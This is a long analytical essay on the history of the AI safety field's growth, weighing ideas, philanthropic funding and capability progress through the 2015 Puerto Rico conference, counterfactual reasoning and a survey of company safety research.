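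Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied how social, intellectual and organisational practices develop and maintain the AI safety community. They examined four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforce one another and bind overlapping groups into an "epistemic community" with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. For example, a student might discover a forum through a university group, follow a career adviser's suggestion, read forecasts that make the problem seem urgent, and enter a prize competition whose winning essays then appear on the forum. Donors pay for much of this activity, but the student encounters ideas at each step.

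*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to propose rules for the field. It highlights the community's reliance on trust and reputation and the danger that its members will all come to think alike. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed has also presented the study's findings as an answer to the larger question of how speculation about very advanced AI became something that policymakers treat as inevitable.

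The study gives the best description of how the community holds together, but it is less useful for judging how much the community's activities enlarged the field. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups such as AI ethics in depth, so a reader cannot tell whether AI safety's forums and prizes were unusual or whether most young fields have something similar. Their question does not cover improvement in AI systems. They say that FTX's grants helped bring the ideas into the mainstream in 2022, which is possible, although the number of safety papers grew faster after those grants ended. The study appeared in a journal issue whose editors, Tech Policy Press reports, objected to the power of "a small cohort of industrialists" over what computer scientists can say. This may have drawn attention towards the community's influence and away from other reasons for its success, though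 it does not make the observations wrong.

Two accounts add links that these three mostly leave out. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) examines campaigns by AI researchers on weapons, safety and their employers' conduct. It attributes their successes to a shared culture and to the researchers' bargaining power, which was high because companies were competing for a small number of experts. Capability progress could therefore have helped safety advocates by making researchers harder to replace, even if it made no one more afraid. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, examines technical experiments, co-author networks and job advertisements. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields" where universities, companies, non-profits and governments exchange people and resources, and where experiments turn speculative risks into something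 tangible. Such experiments require both an old idea and a new AI system.

### Additive, conjunctural and sequential accounts

Histories that include all three causes can make quite different claims about how they relate. In an additive account, each cause contributes its own share independently of the others. In a conjunctural account, the causes work only in combination. In a sequential account, each cause prepares the way for the next. Usually, the ideas come first, money then pays for organisations built around them, and capability progress finally brings an audience.

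| Account | What a new donor achieves | Expected pattern of growth | If the causes had arrived in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The same number of recruits at any time | Some growth whenever any cause strengthens | The same field in the end |
| Conjunctural | Very little until the other causes are present | Little growth, then a rapid rise when the last cause arrives | The same field once all three are present |
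| Sequential | Organisations that later arrivals will use | Each stage draws on the one before | A smaller or different field |

The conjunctural and sequential accounts can both be true, because the field's growth could have needed all three causes in a particular order. They differ on whether the order mattered. If ChatGPT had appeared in 1995, before any safety organisations existed, a purely conjunctural account would predict that the field took off as soon as the donors and arguments caught up. A sequential account would predict that engineers and ethicists had by then taken over the subject and shaped it differently.

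Campos and Schiff's history is mainly sequential. Burden et al. give a conjunctural explanation of the years after 2014, with two causes instead of three. The loop Ahmed and colleagues describe is also conjunctural, although each turn takes time. None of these scholars defends an additive account. Such accounts are more common in public argument, where people say the growth was mostly due to donors or mostly due to ChatGPT.

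### Hoop tests and smoking guns

There are too few yearly totals to separate these accounts, so it makes sense to look closely at a single episode. Political scientists call this process tracing. The investigator follows one case step by step and asks which explanation each piece of evidence favours. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, calls it a fundamental tool of qualitative analysis but complains that scholars often apply it without rigour.

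Much of the rigour comes from asking in advance how much a piece of evidence could prove. A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If someone says that *Superintelligence* persuaded a donor, the donor must have known of its argument before giving. Failing the test greatly weakens the explanation, but passing it proves little, since plenty of people knew the argument and gave nothing. A smoking-gun test is one that strongly supports an explanation if passed. A letter in which the donor wrote "I had refused until I read this book" would pass, but its absence would barely weaken the explanation, because most donors write no such letter. BetterEvaluation, a guide for programme evaluators, also describes evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the rest, but notes that it is rarely available.

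Some invented numbers show the difference between a hoop test and a smoking gun. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking an explanation 50% likely, and the evidence for a hoop test would turn up 95% of the time if the explanation were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Finding the evidence raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%, while failing to find it lowers the probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If the figures for a smoking gun are 30% and 2%, finding it raises the probability to 94%, and not finding it lowers the probability only to 42%. Investigators seldom know the real figures, but they have to make some such judgement whenever they call a document decisive.

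The histories also don't always agree on dates. Campos and Schiff put the founding of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2003 and the publication of *Superintelligence* in 2013, while Burden et al. give 2005 and 2014. The order of events is the same either way, but a one-year difference would matter in judging whether a book came before a donation.

### The Puerto Rico conference and its grants

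The best-documented turning point in the field's history came in early 2015. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) reports that fewer than five people were working full time on AI alignment in mid-2014. In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute, co-founded by MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited about 80 people to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. They included Stuart Russell, Musk, DeepMind staff and the president of the leading scientific society for AI. Tegmark wanted to move the discussion "from worrying to working", as SuperSummary quotes him, and to find money for the work.

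Before the conference, few AI researchers were thinking about safety. By its end, nearly everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, according to *2015*, the institute's review of its year (Conn, 2015). Musk gave $10 million at the end of the meeting. On 22 January the institute invited research proposals and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced 37 winning teams, which would share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

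The explanation from ideas passes a hoop test only if Musk knew the arguments before he gave. He did, since he had praised Bostrom's book in 2014. CSER (2015), an announcement of the gift by a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, mentions that he was also an adviser to the centre. The destination of the money is stronger evidence. By MIRI's account, the conference's list of research priorities cited its earlier work extensively. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a new research centre and MIRI received $300,000, together about a quarter of the first round. A programme that owed nothing to the early writings is unlikely to have chosen those two recipients. This is close to a smoking gun for the claim that ideas shaped the grants, though it does not show that the grants depended on them.

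Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk's explanation for his gift at the time: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He added that he agreed. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was at the San Juan conference, also wrote that Musk was impressed by how quickly researchers were turning to the problem. A statement made that month is better evidence than a memory recorded years later, but this one comes from a press announcement, and Tegmark had been looking for money. Musk could have decided before the conference, in which case the researchers' support was a good reason to announce the gift but not the reason he gave it. No public record shows when he decided, which proves little because private conversations about money rarely leave public records.

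The effect of the money is easier to trace because Open Philanthropy gave a candid account of it. Musk's contribution to the first round was limited to $6 million, and the programme had to spend it evenly over three years, so proposals for one or two years would have left part of it unspent. Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the first applications with help from Amodei and concluded that good ones would fail for lack of funds. The foundation added $1.186 million, enough for about six more projects of average size. It thought the programme was very unlikely to have funded those projects otherwise, but that some of them, though perhaps not most, would probably have found money elsewhere. The second judgement makes the first more believable, because a funder has good reason to leave out such an admission.

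The money also shaped the research. The organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants considered withdrawing because the sums seemed too small for the effort, and some strong teams from leading institutions did. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, the technique that was then transforming AI.

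Capability progress is the least documented of the three causes. It passes its hoop test, because participants did see progress in AI before the conference. Musk's announcement refers to a broad consensus that research was "progressing steadily", and the institute's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) later described its grants as coming amid "rapid industry investment". But Musk's stated reason was what researchers thought, not anything a machine had done. The best evidence is indirect. Between 2007 and 2012 Karnofsky looked for experts who endorsed much the same arguments and found almost none, whereas in January 2015 a roomful of them signed a letter. Neural networks had begun to succeed in between, but so had Bostrom's book, and signing the letter required much less agreement than endorsing Yudkowsky's essays. Capability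 progress probably contributed to the change, but nobody has produced smoking-gun evidence that it did.

The conference also affected a second donor, Open Philanthropy, though yearly totals could not have shown this. It had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists took so little interest in the risks of AI. According to its 2015 report on the subject, it paused the investigation when it heard about the conference, and its staff attended. In March it named AI a priority. Musk's gift was larger that year, but Open Philanthropy later became the field's main funder.

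The episode could still be partly a result of growth that was coming anyway. According to its review of 2015 (MIRI 2016), MIRI had seen signs of rising interest during 2014 and had already planned to expand its research team. People who took part in a successful meeting are also inclined to think that it mattered. Still, the history of the grants can be traced and compared with each of the three accounts.

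### What survives

The additive account is the weakest. It implies that the same $6 million call for proposals would have attracted about as many serious applications in 2007 as in 2015. Open Philanthropy called the programme the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety, so there is no earlier call to compare it with. But it is hard to believe that 300 teams would have applied in 2007, when almost no expert would say in public that the problem was real. The account does hold for small changes, because once the arguments, applicants and review panel were in place, another million dollars paid for more projects.

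MIRI and Bostrom's institute already existed in 2005, when AI was unimpressive and donors were few, so the strictest conjunctural account, in which nothing could happen until all three causes were present, is also wrong. But both institutes stayed tiny, and a weaker claim is still tenable, that each cause had far more effect when the others were present. This interaction makes it impossible to divide the credit by experiment. The Puerto Rico conference fits the weaker claim well for ideas and money. For capability progress, the fit depends on the indirect evidence and on comparisons such as the one with nanotechnology, which had an influential book but neither a working technology nor a large field.

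Capability progress helped AI safety grow twice, before and after the large gifts. Early advances made experts willing to listen to an old argument, and their support encouraged the gifts. ChatGPT later brought a far bigger audience to the organisations those gifts had built. The usual account, in which ideas led to money and capability progress then brought the audience, gets the order wrong. By January 2015, before Musk's money was on offer, neural networks were already succeeding and about 80 researchers, lawyers and executives were discussing the problem. Experts were the first audience, and by Musk's account they helped to bring in the money.

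TASO, a British organisation that evaluates education programmes, passes on advice from the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel that the more an investigator changes a hypothesis, the more important it is to test new predictions from it. Otherwise the result is a "just so" story that explains away each awkward fact in turn. The revised sequence predicts that most people who joined after ChatGPT came through organisations built with earlier money.

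The prediction fits jobs fairly well. Most respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey named, among their main influences, a programme that the foundation was funding, though most of those careers began before ChatGPT. The prediction fits papers badly, since only about 16% of the safety papers at leading conferences in 2026 listed a known safety organisation, training programme or donor. The careers of the 2015 grantees give mixed evidence. One of them, Christiano, later led safety work at OpenAI and founded a research centre that gave rise to an organisation for testing AI companies' models. But he was already working with MIRI when the 2015 grantees were chosen, so the grant did not bring him into the field.

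### Can an account with every cause in it be wrong?

Each of the three accounts rules something out, so evidence could count against it. A sceptic could fairly object to the bare claim that ideas, money and capability progress all mattered, because any new fact would fit one of the three causes. The same could be said of almost any field with a subject, a budget and a technology.

The additive account would be wrong if similar spending brought in very different numbers of people depending on what else was happening. Funders could check this with records they already hold. They could compare similar fellowships from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, adjusting for inflation and higher salaries, and calculate the cost of each person who was still working in the field three years later. A cost that fell several-fold after the release would refute the additive account, while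 one that hardly changed would mean the account deserves more weight than it gets here.

The conjunctural account would be wrong if AI safety grew just as fast somewhere that lacked one of the causes. A clear counterexample would be a country whose universities built a large research community on severe AI risks with no dedicated funding and no contact with the early writings. Interpretability seemed to be a counterexample because it grew enormously on about $1 million in grants, but companies were also paying researchers' salaries. Counting those salaries is legitimate if the definition of "money" included them from the start, as it does here. But if every salary counts as money, the claim becomes impossible to refute, since almost nobody works full time without one. To be testable, the account has to specify a kind and an amount of money, and so far nobody has proposed a figure.

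The sequential account is the easiest to refute, because it makes specific claims about dates and links between people. A letter from the autumn of 2014 in which Musk promised the $10 million would break the link between the researchers' support and his gift. A simple survey could test the later link, from the organisations of the 2010s to the people who arrived after ChatGPT. It would ask a random sample of recent safety authors with no visible ties to the field where they first came across the problem they work on, and check their answers against the works cited in their first safety papers. If most of them had started from a product that misbehaved, and had encountered neither the early writings nor anyone the donors had paid, the sequence would explain the small field of 2022 but not the thousands of papers that came after it.

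## Estimates of what would have happened otherwise

Any claim that ideas, money or capability progress made AI safety grow depends on a guess about what would have happened without that cause. Some of these guesses are much better than others, but nobody can check them directly. For example, a survey could show where recent safety authors first came across the problems they work on, but not what they would have studied if they hadn't.

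### Rules for imagining a different past

*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses six criteria for judging historical counterfactuals, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996. The first is to say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question, and to change one thing at a time. This is hard because the way a change comes about can have effects of its own. Virmajoki had oatmeal for breakfast, but would have eaten bread if the children had finished the oatmeal, and perhaps nothing if nobody had gone shopping. "AI safety without Open Philanthropy" is ambiguous in the same way. If Moskovitz had lost his fortune, Karnofsky could still have recommended the field to other donors. If Karnofsky had remained a sceptic, whatever kept him sceptical might have put off other donors too.

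The assumptions must also be consistent with the imagined change. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways, partly because engineers would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that inventors able to build cars fifty years early would surely have built railways as well. It would be a similar mistake to imagine that the early AI safety community never existed but assume that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced it, since people from that community helped to found both companies.

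Tetlock and Belkin also advise changing as few well-established facts as possible, which rules out scenarios such as Napoleon having missiles. Virmajoki thinks this is good practical advice but not a universal rule. A far-fetched change can still reveal a real cause, though it is harder to judge because there are no similar cases to compare it with. The other three criteria are that the mechanism linking the change to the outcome should fit accepted theory, fit known statistical patterns, and have consequences that can be checked elsewhere. For example, if researchers move to whatever new system they can experiment on, interpretability should have grown quickly with few grants, as it did.

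The estimate also depends on which later events are assumed to stay the same. Someone who asks how Finland would have fared without its Winter War against the Soviet Union has to say whether Finland still allies with Germany afterwards. Both versions of the question are reasonable, but they have different answers. For AI safety, the choice is usually whether to assume that the deep learning boom still happens on schedule.

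A long chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 3% chance of happening. The effects of a large change can also fade. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that the Spanish Armada might have landed an army in England with better luck, but that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon.

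People also tend to overrate turning points. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China, sorted expert opinion into four schools, and estimated the probability that each school would give to five possible futures. When they changed past events that the experts had considered important, the forecasts barely changed. For example, if Taiwan had prepared better to defend itself, the school especially worried about China's power and intentions would have lowered its estimate that China would lash out militarily within ten years only from 39% to 32%. Scoblic and colleagues worked out these probabilities from what experts had said and written, and they call the project a pilot. Still, their suggested explanation, which they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, applies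 well beyond China. He holds that people who imagine alternatives tend to turn unusual events back into normal ones. People can easily imagine the history of AI safety without a $30 million grant or a conference in Puerto Rico, but few think to imagine it without fifty years of falling computer chip prices.

### Without the early writers

The smallest change to history that would remove the early writers' influence is for Yudkowsky's institute to have kept trying to speed up advanced AI, as Campos and Schiff say it did until 2005. Bostrom's book might then have been very different or never have appeared, because he drew heavily on the ideas of the institute's members and had discussed these subjects with them on mailing lists for more than a decade. The scenario here is that he wrote about something else and the deep learning boom happened as it did.

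Other people had already made the basic argument. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon surpass people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who uses a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. This is very close to what researchers now call the alignment problem. Good's paper on the intelligence explosion followed in 1965, and in 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards.

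Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, for example, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. Programmers also ran into small versions of the alignment problem without reading any philosophy. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed, and some scored well by growing tall and falling over. It therefore seems very likely that somebody would have worked out the main ideas of AI safety by the time language models were common.

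However, independent discoveries mostly happen in busy fields where several people are working on the same problem. Turing, Wiener and Good were eminent and widely read, but their warnings didn't lead to a research field. Films didn't produce one either. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968, *The Terminator* in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, so most AI researchers of the 2000s had grown up with dangerous machines on screen. The films may be part of why many of them avoided the subject. They also misrepresent the argument, because their machines usually set out to fight people, whereas Wiener's machine only does what somebody carelessly told it to do.

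The field of AI safety would almost certainly have existed by 2025 without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. GPT-4 would still have alarmed Hinton, who had known Bostrom's argument for years without acting on it. It is less certain when the field would have started. Stuart Russell's textbook had asked in 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded, so he might have started work on safety after 2012. But Karnofsky found almost no experts who endorsed the concern between 2007 and 2012, and the research priorities from the Puerto Rico conference relied heavily on MIRI's work. A start around 2023 therefore seems more likely than one around 2015.

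A late start would have meant very few lost jobs at first, because fewer than five people worked full time on alignment in mid-2014. The larger loss would have come later, among the people those few persuaded. If the whole field had run three years late, it would have had about 400 people in 2025, McAleese's figure for 2022, instead of 1,100. That estimate is probably too low, because ChatGPT would still have alarmed people when it did. The number of papers would have recovered sooner than the number of jobs, since most recent safety papers have no visible tie to the field's institutions.

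The writers' effect on the field's character is much clearer. Without them, a field founded by Russell, Hinton and Bengio would have begun in university departments, without LessWrong. It would probably have paid more attention to misuse and faulty engineering and much less to power-seeking superintelligence. Effective altruism, which supplied many of the field's recruits, might have remained a movement about poverty and farm animals.

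### Without the large donors

Small changes in history would have been enough to remove the large donations to AI safety. Karnofsky began to change his mind after he moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Musk announced his $10 million gift at the end of a single meeting. One participant in an online discussion tried to imagine 100 histories in which effective altruism emerged, and thought that in many of them it would never have taken AI risk seriously. One counterfactual is therefore that Karnofsky's foundation kept to its other causes, Musk gave his money to something else, and Tallinn stopped at $5,000.

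Companies would then have been the main source of money, and they had their own reasons to make models obedient and easy to interpret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted the papers into research areas and assessed how much each area would help a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products.

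| Research area | Papers | Companies' reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Strong: more helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Moderate: better designs, easier hiring, rules that require explanations |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong: products that work in high-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: reassurance for customers and regulators |
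| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: limits on power-seeking might make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Strong: more reliable answers |
| Safety by design (safer alternatives to deep learning) | 2 | Weak: slow and speculative |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: privacy law, fewer damaging leaks |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Weak: bad publicity and legal liability |
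| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrustworthy models | 0 | Weak: little publicity value and no relevant regulation |

The first four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies would probably have done much of that work for commercial reasons. Human feedback is the clearest case because it quickly improves products. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without funding from governments, philanthropists or universities.

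Delaney and colleagues mention in a footnote that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies, but they left the companies' values out of their analysis. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which they suggest may reflect its particular history more than general corporate incentives. A purely commercial laboratory might have published less on interpretability. A history that removes the donors but leaves Anthropic unchanged would also break the rule about consistency. The study covers only published work, and companies have good reason to keep research on robustness secret because it could help attackers. The search also missed some of DeepMind's work on several interacting systems.

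Commercial motives could also have made the research worse. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company has an incentive to design tests its own models will pass, and that an outside tester who depends on the company's fees has a similar incentive, as accountants sometimes do. Without donors, the field would therefore still have had safety tests, but few testers who could risk embarrassing a large company.

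AI safety would have existed without the donors, since researchers at OpenAI and Google were working on it by 2016. Fewer people might have been interested in it, though, without the programmes that donors paid for, and there would have been far fewer jobs. About 250 of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 worked for the three companies, governments or the start-up Goodfire, none of which depended on philanthropy. Universities and companies would have hired some of the others without the donors, but donors had also trained some of the 250.

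Without donor funding, policy and advocacy would probably have shrunk most, because companies have little reason to pay people who campaign for stricter regulation of AI companies. Most of the growth before 2022 would also have come later, since few employers other than donor-funded groups were hiring then. By 2025 the field might have produced almost as many conference papers, but with far fewer people in Washington, London and Brussels to explain them to officials.

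### Without the deep learning boom

The deep learning boom would have happened even if small details of history had been different. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. If they had not entered, somebody else would soon have shown much the same thing, because fast chips, large datasets and the basic algorithms were all available, and a group in Switzerland was already winning smaller contests with networks trained on graphics chips. Preventing the boom would have required a much larger change, such as bigger networks turning out to be no better than small ones.

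Without the boom, AI safety would not have had its donors either. Moskovitz would still have had his Facebook fortune, but Karnofsky would have had little reason to spend much of it on AI without the prospect of transformative systems.

Nobody seems to have counted the people in the field before 2012, but the first figures after that are tiny. If the two institutes' combined spending, $1.75 million in 2014, had doubled every three years without any striking progress in AI, they would have been spending $28 million by 2026, enough for about 140 people at $200,000 each. That is only about an eighth of the field's size in 2025, and the assumed growth rate is generous, since MIRI had taken 14 years to reach its share of the 2014 sum. Research on nanotechnology's risks progressed slowly, so a few dozen people seems a better guess.

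Without the progress in AI capabilities since 2012, the field would still have existed, as it did before then. More of its researchers would still have been philosophers and mathematicians working on idealised machines. Agent foundations would have been a large part of the work instead of a tiny one, and researchers could not have looked for deception inside language models or asked people to rate the models' answers.

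These cases show that how much a cause mattered is separate from how easily it could have been different. Capability progress probably made the greatest difference to the field's size, but no one person or organisation could have prevented it. The donors made a smaller difference, and they would have been absent if a few people had decided differently. An explanation of the field's size should therefore emphasise capability progress, while an account of whose choices mattered has more reason to emphasise the donors.

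### The debate under Matthews's essay

When Matthews withdrew his criticism of AI safety in 2026, one reader replied that the movement might have been right about AI but made little difference to it. The reader argued that films had already spread the fear of intelligent machines, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings once language models improved. Companies would have studied interpretability anyway, the reader said, because customers do not want a black box. Australia's government mostly talked about deepfake pornography and lost jobs, so it might have created a safety institute without any lobbying. The reader could not name a breakthrough from MIRI in 25 years or from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, in five, but admitted knowing little about the field.

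Other readers replied by listing things the movement had built or helped to staff, including government testing institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes, and research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. They said much of this had depended on people willing to accept lower pay and less glamorous jobs, and that getting work done sooner was valuable even if it would have happened anyway. Another reader objected that these examples did not address the sceptic's doubts about whether they made AI safer and whether the movement was needed to bring them about.

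The sceptic's doubt about what would have happened anyway matters for explaining growth, and the answer varies from one example to another. The other doubt, about whether the work succeeded, is not relevant here because a field can grow rapidly without making anyone safer. The lack of a breakthrough at MIRI is not evidence of what made AI safety large, and the institutes, evaluators and training programmes count as growth however well or badly they work.

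AI control is the movement's best example of research that might not have happened without it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three leading companies up to July 2024. The only paper they knew of that explicitly called its subject control came from Redwood. They speculated that companies might dislike the publicity, since control assumes that a company's own models could have intentions the company does not want. But they noted that older methods were technically similar, and they expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Redwood probably made the research happen earlier and gave it a name, but this does not show that nobody else would have done it.

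Differences between companies weaken the sceptic's argument about interpretability, because they suggest that market pressure alone would have produced less of this research, or produced it later. If customers' dislike of black boxes were the main reason for the research, every large AI company should be doing plenty of it. One reader compared rough counts of citations to companies' recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead, OpenAI behind them, and everyone else far behind. The reader expected the same order under almost any definition. People worried about AI's dangers helped to found all three leading companies. Microsoft and Meta have at least as many customers to reassure, but they are among the companies far behind. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the same three companies lead in many other kinds of AI research.

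The sceptic is more convincing about governments. A minister can worry about deepfakes without Bostrom's arguments, and public money for AI safety arrived only after ChatGPT. The movement probably had more influence on what the institutes did and whom they hired than on whether they were created, because when governments wanted experts on the dangers of advanced AI, most of those available had come through donor-funded programmes.

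One reader suggested that critics would do better to argue that early safety thinking started the race to build advanced AI sooner and sped it up. If it did, the movement could have made AI more dangerous overall.

### Safety ideas and money behind capability progress

If that criticism is right, capability progress cannot be an independent cause of AI safety's growth. Several historical links connect the field's ideas and donors to the companies that now lead AI development.

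In the earliest case, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. Campos and Schiff describe DeepMind as the first AI company with the stated aim of developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at any intellectual task. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Elon Musk said he backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total hold on AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He said the plan had effects he never anticipated, including the departure of the people who founded Anthropic, and that it ultimately sped up the AI race.

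Musk has reasons to tell the story this way. He founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports his testimony that he gave OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which it used to create an $800 billion company. The trial did not settle what the founders intended. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the jury rejected the case in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. Even so, his admission that OpenAI sped up the race is fairly credible, because it reflects badly on his own judgement. It also shows that his motive was partly a fear of one company's power, which is related to but distinct from the fear of uncontrollable machines.

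Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was nearly as large as Musk's whole contribution. Its main purpose was to secure a board seat and so some influence over OpenAI's decisions. Karnofsky said in a 2023 interview that faster AI progress was bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI had also set some good precedents and probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have taken its place. He did not consider the grant one of the foundation's better or worse ones.

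Participants in an online argument about the grant tried to quantify this trade-off. One thought that making the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an excellent trade. Another suspected that even a 0.1% increase in speed would outweigh a 5% gain in focus, but said a good counterargument could change their mind. One participant saw OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to alignment as proof that the grant had worked. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work within a year.

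The money may matter less than the people who went to work at OpenAI. The participant who thought the grant was a bargain also guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years, a larger effect than most people they spoke to would accept. Safety research itself probably contributed to the speedup too, since learning from human feedback helped make ChatGPT so popular.

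Anthropic has the closest ties to the field's donors. Tallinn led its $124 million first funding round in 2021, in which Moskovitz took part, and Bankman-Fried led its $580 million second round in 2022. Ordinary investors were also backing language-model start-ups, but they usually put in much less. Cohere, whose founders included former Google researchers, raised about $165 million in the same two years, less than a quarter of Anthropic's total. The largest technology companies began to invest in Anthropic only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Without the safety donors, Anthropic could probably still have raised money in 2021 and 2022, but it might have had to grow more slowly or promise a commercial product sooner.

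The opposing view is that rich companies would soon have built the same systems. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant, and could have spent that money on a laboratory of its own. The success of neural networks in 2012 and the fall in the cost of computing did not depend on anyone in AI safety.

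The long causal chain also weakens the claim that the field created its own alarm. For ChatGPT not to have appeared by 2022 without Yudkowsky, at least four things must be true: DeepMind would have failed without Thiel, Google would have seemed much less threatening to Musk without DeepMind, nobody else would have founded a similar laboratory, and no existing company would have released a comparable chatbot in time. If each independently had an even chance, the probability of all four would be about 6%. The case for Anthropic is stronger because it needs fewer steps, but Anthropic released its first chatbot after ChatGPT, so it can't explain why the public first took notice.

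These arguments apply better to the abilities of AI systems than to people's awareness of them. Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but did not offer it to the public, and it released a competitor, Bard, only in 2023. Without OpenAI, similar technology might have existed by 2022 or 2023 but stayed inside Google for longer. The public would then have encountered advanced AI later, perhaps in a more powerful form. Since AI safety's growth depended on awareness as well as ability, OpenAI's founders may have had more effect on when the field grew than on the technology.

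A delay of a year or two would also change how to divide the credit. In the invented field of 1,100 people, removing the ideas left 200 because money and capability progress stayed in place. If capability progress had depended entirely on the ideas, removing them would have left nobody, and their but-for share would have risen from 900 to 1,100. The real dependence is partial and mostly affects timing, so the correct adjustment is smaller. That adjustment would matter a lot for a headcount in 2023 but much less for one in 2035, by which time Google or another company would probably have caught up.

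Defenders of field-building argue that anyone who blames the movement for speeding up AI companies should also credit it with the concern about catastrophic risk that came with them. A world with slower AI but no such concern, they say, might have faced the danger less prepared. Critics can reply that a slower race would have given governments and scientists more time to become concerned without the movement. Both arguments depend on how long the delay would have been. DeepMind's early fundraising records would be a good place to look for evidence. If another investor offered similar terms, Yudkowsky's introduction hardly mattered, but if everyone else refused, the case that the field helped to start the race would be much stronger.

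## How each side chooses its evidence

DeepMind's early fundraising records might settle one link in that chain, but most people in the public dispute argue without them. Since 2023 they have relied mainly on funding totals and opinion polls, which both leave plenty of room for choice. A total depends on which grants and years are counted, and a poll can show that people are worried about AI without showing what worried them.

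### The growth of the money account

The money account began with a fairly narrow claim about jobs in Washington. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which depended on it for almost all its funding. In spring 2023 it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation, an influential think tank, for work on AI and biological threats.

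These names, employers and sums are strong evidence of who paid whom, but weaker evidence of what Congress would have done otherwise. Supporters and critics of the network both told Politico that it owed much of its success to a shortage of technical staff in Washington, a gap like the one that let philosophers into American medicine. After hearing experts including RAND's Jeff Alstott in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said their testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His wording suggests that he was already afraid, perhaps because of GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier.

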